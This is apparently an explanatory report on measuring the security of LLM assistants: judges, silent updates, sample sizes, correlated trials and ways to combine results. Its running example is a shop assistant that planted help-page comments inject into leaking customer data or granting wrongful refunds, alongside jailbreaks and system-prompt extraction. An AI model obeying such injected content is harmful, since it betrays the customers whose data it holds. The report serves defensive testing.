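| Hardware | Small differences in calculation change a close choice between tokens | Fix the hardware and software if it runs the model itself, or treat this as more random variation |
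| Silent updates | The provider changes the model without changing its name | Request a dated version, and rerun a small fixed set at the start and end of each round |
| Changed filters or instructions | The model stays the same, but the software around it does not | Record its own settings, and test through the service that customers use |
| A changed judge | A new judge gives different verdicts on the same replies | Save every reply and have the new judge assess the old ones too |

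The measured success rate of an attack can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time on average when scored by a judge that looked for keywords, but 2.7% of the time when scored by a language model with detailed instructions. A team that upgraded its judge between tests could easily mistake the resulting drop for a security improvement.

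Hardware affects repeatability. Providers process many customers' requests together, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the probabilities a model calculates for its next token. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Setting the temperature to 0 does not prevent either problem.

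To look for silent updates, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted model services every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply, tested whether the averages had shifted, and found 37 likely changes. Hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only ordinary replies. It uses inputs for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model affects the answer.

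These methods can detect a change but can't show whether it affects security. They could also miss a new filter for harmful text, since the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger it. The shop still needs to rerun some attacks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that companies check each update against their own standards and block it if it fails. They can do this only if the provider lets them keep using the old version for a while.

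Dated version names are a limited guide to which model was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, all of which offered dated or otherwise versioned names. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the provider's safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Results can also depend on the host. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have.

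Abraham and Bucknall worked only from public information, and one of them did all the scoring, although the other checked the evidence. Their finding means that customers could not tell if providers secretly swapped models, not that providers do so. The hosting company Replicate already has a technical solution. It identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a tester can check later that the version is identical.

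### What record should a test run leave?

PromptSecurity, the testing platform Hong and colleagues built for their study of attacks and defences, describes every experiment by its model, attack, defence, samples and judge. It also saves each run's settings, costs and times. The shop's record could look like this.

| Component | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, dated version, temperature and maximum length of reply |
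| Attack | The method, the text of each comment and the number of attempts |
| Defence | The version of each filter and the rule that blocks outside images |
| Samples | An identifier for each of the 100 goals, with its invented customer and question |
| Judge | The script, the model judge's version and the exact prompt it received |
| Costs | The number of calls to each model, including those that wrote or judged attacks, and the running time |
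| Times | When each conversation took place |

The record also includes every prompt, reply and verdict. PromptSecurity tests single exchanges with a model, so the shop has to add what the platform does not cover, including the system prompt, the permissions of the record and refund tools, and a copy of the help index. The copy is needed because a new article could push a malicious comment out of the search results.

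Hong and colleagues consider two results directly comparable only if all the components and their relevant settings match. If the leak rate has risen since March, the team can compare the two records and change one component at a time until it finds the cause. The identifiers also let the team compare results goal by goal, which is more informative than comparing totals.

Even a perfect record can't always make a test repeatable. If the team runs a model on its own computers, it can replay a test exactly by using the same seeds, hardware and software. Hong and colleagues treat each result from a hosted model as a measurement tied to a particular time. Abraham and Bucknall likewise say that a fixed seed can reduce variation while a version stays in service, but the provider can still replace that version. For example, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, so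 nobody can repeat an old test of it there.

The shop should therefore report its leak rate with the test dates and the model version, for example "3% between 2 and 6 March" followed by the version name. Other people may not be able to rerun the conversations, but they can still read the saved replies and check the verdicts.

### Missing details in published research

Security researchers often leave out details that others would need to repeat their work. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 relevant papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls, such as unchecked labels from a model judge and conclusions about untested models. Two reviewers read each paper, and every paper had at least one pitfall. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found.

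The most common pitfall was failing to identify the model precisely. It affected 53 papers throughout and another nine in part, and none of the 62 mentioned it as a limitation.

Evertz and colleagues then ran four case studies to see how much such problems could matter:

- **Unclear model versions.** They put a secret key in the system prompt and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version of several models. The success rate was 4.63% for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% for another. Results also depended on quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B, from different sources, gave up the key in 15% and 58% of attempts.
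- **Leaked test data.** They trained a model to find vulnerable code and added part of the test set to its training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the model's F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion to the leak.
- **Truncated input.** About half of the vulnerable functions in three popular datasets were longer than 512 tokens, the limit of at least one model in eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities. These models might never see the faulty line.
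- **Training on synthetic data.** They trained a small coding model on its own output for ten generations. The generated code became steadily less like the original code, and its quality varied more.

The first case study is the most relevant to security testing. If a paper reported only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", a reader would not know which of the two success rates applied. But the rates for the three versions of GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 1.81% to 2.31%, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 attempts each. All of these models are now old, so the rates are only of historical interest.

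In a follow-up to the second case study, Evertz and colleagues gave seven widely used models the first half of each of 100 code change descriptions and 100 functions from one of the datasets. None of the models could complete any of them from memory, so the researchers found no sign that leaked data had inflated the scores.

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, but that doesn't necessarily make their results wrong. A missing version number, for example, only makes a result hard to repeat, and some pitfalls are unavoidable when a provider keeps its training data secret. Only about half of the papers studied the security of language models themselves, while the rest used models for tasks such as finding bugs. Evertz and colleagues didn't rerun the papers' experiments, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

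### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the shop's team tries an attack n times and it never works. By the repeated-attempts formula, an attack with a true success rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of failing every time. The usual 95% upper bound on the success rate is the p at which that chance is 5%. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Independent trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
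|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The team can therefore claim a rate below 1% after 300 clean trials, but after ten it can't rule out an attack that works a quarter of the time. These figures use a one-sided bound. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses a two-sided one, which allows for error in both directions and raises the upper limit after ten clean trials to 31%. A report should state which version it uses.

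A rule that requires 300 clean trials will also fail many good systems. If an attack's true success rate is 0.5%, half the permitted level, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a successful attack. The team could instead plan a longer test that allows a few successes. One success in about 475 trials, or two in about 630, would also support a claim of "below 1%". The team has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because otherwise it could keep adding trials until the result looked good.

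Once some attacks succeed, the team can calculate a confidence interval for the success rate. In the recruiting example, attacks succeeded in 12 of 200 CVs, or 6%, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. Comparing two systems takes more trials than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3%, a team needs about 750 independent trials before the repair and another 750 after it.

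These numbers apply to each dimension separately. To claim a rate below 1% in each of the 13 tested cells of its coverage table, the shop would need at least 3,900 trials. Reserving that standard for the cells marked "deep" would make more sense.

Small samples are common in published work that covers many dimensions. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) compared ten Llama models using 100 adversarial prompts, ten for each of the ten OWASP categories. They asked each model whether each prompt was safe and calculated the share it labelled unsafe. The study therefore measures how well models recognise attacks, and a model could recognise an attack and still obey it, or fail to recognise one and not obey it.

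Llama 3.1 8B Instruct recognised all ten prompt injections and none of the ten attempts to extract a system prompt. Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that the model is highly resilient to prompt injection and almost entirely vulnerable to system prompt extraction. Even if the test is taken only as a measure of recognition, the true recognition rate for similar prompts could still be 74% for injections and 26% for extraction attempts. The difference between the two categories is too large to be due to chance, but neither result justifies such strong wording.

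Smaller differences in the study are much less reliable. Two other models recognised five and seven of the ten prompt injections, with overlapping 95% intervals of 24% to 76% and 40% to 89%. The detailed results contain 30 scores, one for each of three models in ten categories. Even if every model had a 70% chance of recognising each attack, there would be about a 58% chance of at least one score of ten out of ten.

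### Ten samples of 100 prompts are not 1,000 trials

The formulas above assume independent trials. A team can easily break this assumption by running 100 prompts ten times each and reporting 1,000 trials. If a prompt has worked nine times, it will probably work a tenth time, so the last run adds little information about other prompts.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results for one prompt are. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 0, every prompt has the same chance of success, and repeats are as informative as new prompts. If ρ is 1, each prompt either always works or never does, and repeats are worthless. For m runs per prompt, the equivalent number of independent trials is:

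total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 prompts, ten runs each and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, this gives 1,000 / 5.5, or about 180 independent trials. More runs per prompt would add little, because even with unlimited runs each prompt counts as at most 1/ρ = 2 independent trials, or 200 for all 100 prompts.

The shop's test had 100 conversations for each of 100 goals and an average leak rate of 3%. The four vulnerability patterns described earlier could all produce that average, but they have very different correlations.

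| How vulnerable the 100 goals are | Correlation | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval for similar goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 have a 3% chance per attempt | 0 | 10,000 | 2.7% to 3.4% |
| 50 have a 6% chance, the rest none | 0.03 | About 2,500 | 2.4% to 3.8% |
| 10 have a 30% chance, the rest none | 0.28 | About 350 | 1.7% to 5.4% |
| 3 always succeed, the rest never do | 1 | 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% |

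A team that treated all 10,000 conversations as independent would report the narrow interval in the first row whatever the pattern.

In practice, correlations can be high. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, about 80% of the problems gave the same result all five times. Repeating the test without limit would have narrowed the interval for the typical model by only 14%. The models were solving programming problems at a low temperature, so attacks on a more random system may have lower correlations.

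Asking a model judge the same question repeatedly also adds little independent information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

If none of the 1,000 runs succeeds, the team can't estimate the correlation between repeats because the results don't vary. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.3% if the runs were independent, but 3% if repeats added no information. Without evidence from a similar test, it is safer to count only the 100 prompts and report the 3% bound.

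A simple way to handle repeats is to average the results for each prompt and treat the 100 averages as the data. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) does this with agents' tasks. Hong and colleagues use bootstrap resampling. They draw 100 prompts at random from their original 100, allowing the same prompt to appear more than once, and recalculate the result. They do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They use the same draws for every system they compare, so an unusually easy set of prompts does not favour one of them.

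Repeats are still worthwhile if new test cases are expensive. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per item is √((w / b) × (c / r)), where w is the variation within items, b is the variation between them, c is the cost of a new item, and r is the cost of a run. With a correlation of 0.5, w and b are equal. If the shop pays £5 to write and check a new comment and 5p for each conversation, it should run each comment √100 = 10 times. If a new comment cost 20p, two runs would be best.

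The team also needs to repeat trials for reasons other than precision. It needs at least two runs per prompt to estimate the correlation, and many more to find attacks that work only occasionally. Princeton University researchers, who ran each task five times in their study of agents, advise against treating a single run as proof of reliable performance.

### These test items, or all items like them?

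The right interval depends on what the team wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

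In the last row of the table above, three of the 100 comments always cause a leak and 97 never do, so the shop knows almost exactly how its assistant responds to them. Rerunning them would give 3% again. The shop knows much less about comments it has not written, for which the true rate could be anywhere from 1.0% to 8.5%. A report that gives only one interval should specify whether it applies to the tested comments or to new ones.

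Testers often pool all the runs to calculate an interval, but the result is the wrong width both for new problems and for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues found that these intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to separate.

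Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, adapted to attacks, the method assumes that:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + d

Here p is the chance that a particular attack works, a is the system's overall vulnerability, and d is the effect of that attack. The left side converts p into a number that can take any value. The method estimates a and the spread of d together, usually assuming that d follows a bell curve. It can then estimate the average success rate for new attacks from the same population.

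Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks of general ability. NIST's February 2026 summary, *New Report*, describes the results. The mixed models' estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but often had narrower intervals. The extra precision comes from additional assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, they answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. For the shop, the same average leak rate could come from a few comments that nearly always cause a leak or from many that occasionally do. The estimates for individual questions can help evaluators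 find faulty ones, such as an attack that never works on any system because the tester made a mistake.

Some safety researchers already use such statistical models. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), whose tests include a safety benchmark, uses a model that gives each prompt its own effect to account for repeated runs.

Mixed models are less suited to some security results. If three comments always work and 97 never do, a bell curve poorly describes how attacks differ. If no attack works, the data contain almost no information about the spread of d, and the method depends heavily on its assumptions.

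The wider population is also unclear, because nobody has a list of all the comments a thief might write, and a thief would look for comments that work rather than choose at random. The interval therefore applies only to comments like the ones the team wrote, and it will be too low if real attackers write better ones. To check, the shop could ask two different testers to write another 100 comments without seeing the first set. If 15 of the new comments cause leaks, compared with three of the old ones, the difference is too large to blame on chance, and the team should stop using 3% as an estimate for attacks in general.

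## Can results across dimensions be combined into one verdict?

The shop's team now has a success rate for each dimension it tested, but the shop has to decide whether to release the assistant. A single total score would make that decision easier. Whether adding the rates makes sense depends partly on how much the dimensions overlap, because adding two measurements of the same weakness counts it twice.

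### Do the dimensions measure separate things?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or refusal. If the groups are right, benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. The researchers measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

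They excluded eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best model barely beat the median one, and on the other four, scores seemed to depend on whether a model used the expected answer format. Among the remaining 48, benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, consistently gave similar results, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful text), many correlations were near or below zero, so a buyer looking for the model that best refuses harmful requests could end up with a different model depending on the benchmark.

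A second analysis used answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid 20% of the results and predicted them twice, first assuming that each model had one underlying ability for both benchmarks, then assuming a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities improved the score by an average of 0.012 for two benchmarks of the same capability and 0.032 for two benchmarks of the same safety concept. The improvement was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal of harmful requests and the other over-refusal.

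Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that a safety concept may have several parts, and a model can be strong on one and weak on another. That is also a reason to distrust a single score for "refusal", even if every benchmark behind it is sound.

In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format also predicted agreement between benchmarks, about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark resembled other multiple-choice tests more than the refusal benchmarks scored by a model judge. However, nearly all the refusal benchmarks used a model judge and the reasoning benchmarks did not, so the effects of format and concept are hard to separate.

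Only some of the concepts are relevant to security.

| Concept | Relevance to security |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Direct, since some of the benchmarks use jailbreaks |
| Privacy | Partial: one benchmark tests leaks of personal information, and another tests judgement about privacy |
| Unsafe behaviour | Partial: one benchmark tests dangerous knowledge, including about cyberattacks, while another tests flattery |
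| Safety detection | Indirect, for models that work as filters or judges |
| Over-refusal | Indirect, as a cost of defences |
| Bias and ethics | None, unless an attacker causes the failure |
| Reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation | None directly, though ability can affect the other scores |

None of the benchmarks tests prompt injection, and the researchers left out tasks with more than one turn. The study therefore doesn't show whether data leaks and wrongful refunds are separate weaknesses. The shop's team could use the study's method to find out, by running its own tests on a few dozen models and checking whether the models that leak data also issue wrongful refunds.

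### What a model gains in one dimension and loses in another

Deniz and colleagues looked for such patterns in the results of aiXamine's nine services. Across 121 models, the score for resisting jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the score for answering harmless requests. They call this the safety tax and say it forces providers to choose between protection and usefulness. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety alignment but refused about a third of harmless requests.

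The trade-off seems to be a common result of current training methods that developers can sometimes avoid, so "forces" is too strong. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between models, and some models did well on both measures. GPT-5-mini, which the paper's main table calls GPT-5, scored 90.2 on jailbreaks and 87.9 on harmless requests.

Privacy scores were almost unrelated to most of the other scores. Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 for resisting jailbreaks and 48.4 for privacy, while GPT-4o scored 51.4 and 91.1. GPT-5-mini's overall score was 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o's, but its privacy score was 21.7 points lower. Deniz and colleagues present this as a change between generations, but GPT-5-mini is a small model and GPT-4o is a full-sized one, so the difference may have other causes. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the figures are now more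 useful for showing that an overall score can hide a weakness than for choosing a model.

Scores on other services were correlated, at 0.73 for hallucination and code security and 0.75 for the two services that test unusual or deliberately altered wording. aiXamine's overall score is a plain average of the nine services, so any general ability these services share counts several times, while privacy counts once.

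Even the score for one dimension can hide large differences between categories. Within each jailbreak test, the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47 points. A model might therefore resist role-play but fail against encoded text, and still get a respectable overall jailbreak score.

### Five ways to combine the results

Suppose the shop is choosing between two assistants and has tested both in its five dimensions: customer data leaks, wrongful refunds, harmful or misleading replies, an exposed system prompt and an exhausted service. System A fails 10% of the tests in every dimension. System B fails 50% in one dimension and none in the other four.

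| Method | System A | System B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 10% | Tie |
| Weighted average, with 40% of the weight on B's weak dimension | 10% | 20% | A |
| Weighted average, with 5% of the weight on B's weak dimension | 10% | 2.5% | B |
| Worst dimension | 10% | 50% | A |
| Minimum standard: at most 15% failures in each dimension | Pass | Fail | A |
| Minimum standard: at most 5% failures in each dimension | Fail | Fail | Neither |
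| Profile with no total | Five rates of 10% | One rate of 50% and four of 0% | The reader decides |

The sensible choice depends on where B is weak. If B's weakness is exposing its system prompt, B is clearly better, because the shop's prompt contains no passwords and A leaks customer data in 10% of tests. If B's weakness is granting wrongful refunds, the shop could still use B and have an employee approve every refund. A's weaknesses are harder to contain because they affect everything the assistant does. If B's weakness is leaking data, the shop should reject B, but A's 10% leak rate is probably too high as well, so being better than B would be a poor reason to release A.

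The comparison also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants customer data cares only about that dimension. A vandal who would be happy with any of the five failures would find the two systems nearly equally weak. If attempts are independent, trying each dimension once would produce at least one success 41% of the time against A (1 − 0.9^5) and 50% of the time against B. With three attempts in each dimension, the figures are 79% and 88%.

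An average lets a good result in one dimension make up for a bad one in another, so a developer can improve the average by adding easy tests. If the shop added a sixth dimension in which B never failed, B's average failure rate would fall from 10% to 8.3% without any change to B.

Pooling all the attempts also produces a weighted average, though testers may not intend it. Suppose the shop finds 300 leaks in 10,000 conversations and 40 wrongful refunds in 200. The rates are 3% and 20%, but the pooled rate is 3.3% because nearly all the attempts were about leaks. In *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026) tested five mostly older models with six categories of attack and reported overall vulnerability rates from 11.9% to 29.8%. What such a rate means depends on how many prompts each category contributed.

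Explicit weights are better because readers can disagree with them. Deniz and colleagues rescored their top 15 models with weights for six types of use, and four different models came first. GPT-4o ranked first for research and 14th for coding. When they tried 10,000 random sets of weights, one of the four models with the highest unweighted averages came first in 82% of them, so the broad groups were fairly stable even though the order within them was not.

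Ready-made weights may not suit a particular product. The profile for customer chatbots gives more weight to fairness, answering harmless requests and coping with unusual wording. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first under this profile, with scores of 70.3 for jailbreaks and 65.1 for privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked sixth, with 98.5 and 78.7. The shop's assistant is a customer chatbot, but it can also issue refunds and read customer records, so the shop might reasonably prefer Claude Haiku 4.5.

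Basing the overall verdict on the worst dimension makes sense because attackers look for weak points. But it penalises thorough testing, since the more dimensions a team measures, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. If a system's true failure rate is 10% in all five dimensions and the team runs 50 independent tests in each, the worst measured rate will average about 15%. This method also treats every dimension as equally important, so an exposed system prompt could determine the verdict.

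Minimum standards avoid that problem if each dimension has its own limit. The shop might allow a 1% rate for data leaks and 30% for an exposed system prompt. The team has to judge harm to set these limits, but it can do so before seeing the results. It also has to allow for chance, because a good system with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of passing them all. Minimum standards can't rank two systems that both pass, so a profile is still useful for choosing between them.

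### Severity scores and grades

Success rates measure how often attacks work, but not how much damage they do. Conventional security has a standard scale for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to IBM's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, the system's creators wanted to replace incompatible scoring systems, many of them proprietary. The current version, 4.0, has four groups of measures: base, threat, environmental and supplemental.

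The scale relies on expert judgement. In a 2022 draft, NIST examined how well the version 3 base score formula matched the opinions of the experts who maintain it. A formula can match expert opinion and still be a poor guide to a particular company's losses.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to AI agents. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts with the CVSS score of the technical flaw and adds to it according to ten features of the agent, on the theory that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. The features include how freely the agent acts, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it can modify itself. Each scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present.

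The shop's assistant would score 1 for autonomy because it issues refunds without approval, perhaps 0.5 for tools because its tools have narrow permissions, and 0 for self-modification. If an employee had to approve every action, the autonomy score would fall to 0. Safe design can reduce the amount added to the CVSS score, but it can't bring the total below the CVSS score for the flaw itself.

The scale puts the levels of each feature in order, but it provides no evidence that the half-point steps between them are equally large. For example, an agent's memory score rises by 0.5 when it gets long-term memory instead of notes that last one session. Its autonomy score rises by the same amount when it moves from acting alone in a test environment to acting alone in a critical system, though this change seems much more dangerous than the first.

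The ten features also don't include the attack success rate, so the shop should report it alongside severity, for example "a severe flaw that worked in 3% of conversations". It should use severity mainly to decide what to repair first.

The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a standards body, turns success rates into a grade. WDTA's *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) sorts attacks into four levels by what the attacker knows:

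- **L1, random:** ordinary questions in many variations.
- **L2, blind-box:** known techniques such as role play, used without feedback from the model.
- **L3, black-box:** attacks developed on other models or revised using the model's replies.
- **L4, white-box:** attacks that use the model's internal parameters.

The tester calculates a success rate for each level, takes a weighted average and subtracts it from 100%. A score above 90 is "Outstanding", 80 to 90 is "Good", 60 to 80 is "Qualified" and anything lower is "Normal". The suggested weights are 40%, 40%, 20% and 0% for a model with private parameters, and 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% for an open model.

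Suppose attacks on a private model succeed 2% of the time at L1, 5% at L2 and 35% at L3. The weighted rate is 0.8% + 2% + 7% = 9.8%, so the model scores 90.2 and is rated "Outstanding", although more than a third of the adaptive (L3) attacks succeeded. An open model could fail against every L4 attack and still score 90 if it resisted all the others. The weights are meant to reflect how likely each kind of attack is, but a determined attacker will skip the kinds that fail.

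WDTA's method also gives every risky answer the same weight, whether it is an insult or a leak of personal data. Refusing harmless requests doesn't lower the score, so a model that refused everything would get 100. These grades come from version 1.0, published in April 2024, and WDTA may have revised them since.

All of these methods rely on a judgment about how different kinds of harm compare. A plain average counts a 1% fall in data leaks the same as a 1% fall in offensive replies. Weights change how much each counts relative to the other, and severity scores build such a comparison into a formula. Under minimum standards, no improvement elsewhere can make up for a failure, which seems right for leaked addresses but too strict for an exposed system prompt.

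### A verdict based on an argument

Another approach, which engineers call a safety case, is to state what would make the system acceptable and then argue from the evidence that it meets that standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

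*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help inexperienced people cause large-scale harm. The UK's AI Security Institute worked on it with outside researchers and, in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, describes the purpose as connecting safeguard tests to release decisions. The safety case's main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more expected harm than a threshold T.

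The argument begins with a test in which each member of a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil a representative set of harmful requests written by experts. The developer records how many requests each person gets through and how long it takes. Another team measures how much time an attacker would lose to account bans. The result is an estimate of how much the safeguards slow people down, which an attack success rate does not provide.

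The developer then estimates the harm with this formula:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The safeguards change p(t). If someone needs four weeks with an unprotected assistant to reach a 2% chance of success, and the safeguards add eight weeks, that person needs 12 weeks to reach the same 2%.

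Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain fraud. Half give up after four weeks and half after 12, and each success causes £2 million of damage.

| Situation | Chance of success after 4 weeks | Chance after 12 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 1 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds half a success a year, or £1 million of expected damage. If T is £1.5 million, the developer can release it. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that removes the delay, the added damage rises to £11 million. The developer therefore has to keep testing after release and respond before the risk exceeds T.

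Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer can respond within a month. In their simulation, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took about three months to push the risk over the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use it. The three-month figure depends on illustrative inputs, and the argument fails for harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

The case also holds only if the requests are representative, the red team is more skilled than the attackers, the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, and there is no other route to the harm. For many of these claims, the only evidence in the example is expert assessment. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. An argument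 can therefore look more solid than it is, but a critic can at least see which claim to dispute.

The shop could write a much smaller safety case. Suppose it will accept an expected loss of ten customer records from one malicious comment. About 200 customers a day ask questions that bring up the comment, and staff can find and remove it within three days. If the assistant leaks one record in at most 1% of these conversations, the expected loss is at most 200 × 3 × 1% = 6 records, and the assistant passes. At 3%, the expected loss would be 18 records, and it would fail. The shop could then improve the assistant, or it could find and remove malicious comments within a day, which would reduce the expected loss to 200 × 1 × 3% = 6 records. The shop could not have identified the second option from a score for the model alone.

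### Should there be a single number?

Buyers and regulators have good reasons to want a single verdict. A small business can't study nine scores for each of 20 models, and a regulator supervising hundreds of products needs a way to decide which to examine first. CVSS became useful partly because it replaced many private scales with a common one. If testers refuse to publish a total, someone else will probably calculate one, perhaps with worse weights. The broad groups in Deniz and colleagues' study were stable, which suggests that a total can separate strong models from weak ones, even if it can't show which of the top four is best.

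The case against combining results seems stronger when the decision is whether to release a particular product. Attackers can target its weakest defence, and a total score can rise while the dimension that matters most gets worse. A published total also becomes a target. A developer who wants a higher total will work on whatever raises it most easily, which may be a dimension where the product was already safe. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. It recommends reporting evidence about ability, robust behaviour and governance separately instead of as one safety score.

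Buyers and regulators can compare products without a total score if everyone reports the same dimensions under the same threat model and with the same number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban found no multi-dimension protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models, so these comparisons are still difficult. A total score would not fix this, because it would combine figures that are not comparable.

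A regulator could set a minimum standard for each dimension and require developers to publish the results for every dimension. Buyers could rule out products that fail any of these standards and apply their own weights to the rest. A broad grade might still help with a first selection, as long as a serious failure in any one dimension caps the grade. Under that rule, the private model that failed against 35% of adaptive attacks could not be rated "Outstanding", however well it handled ordinary questions.

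For its own assistant, the shop might set three limits in advance: 1% for data leaks, 2% for wrongful refunds and 30% for an exposed system prompt. It should compare each limit with the upper end of the confidence interval, not the measured rate. If the data leak rate is 0.4% with an interval of 0.2% to 0.9%, the assistant passes on that dimension. If the refund rate is 1.5% with an interval of 0.7% to 3.2%, the team has not shown that the assistant meets the limit. The verdict could then be "release, with an employee approving every refund", which is more useful to the shop than a score of 94.
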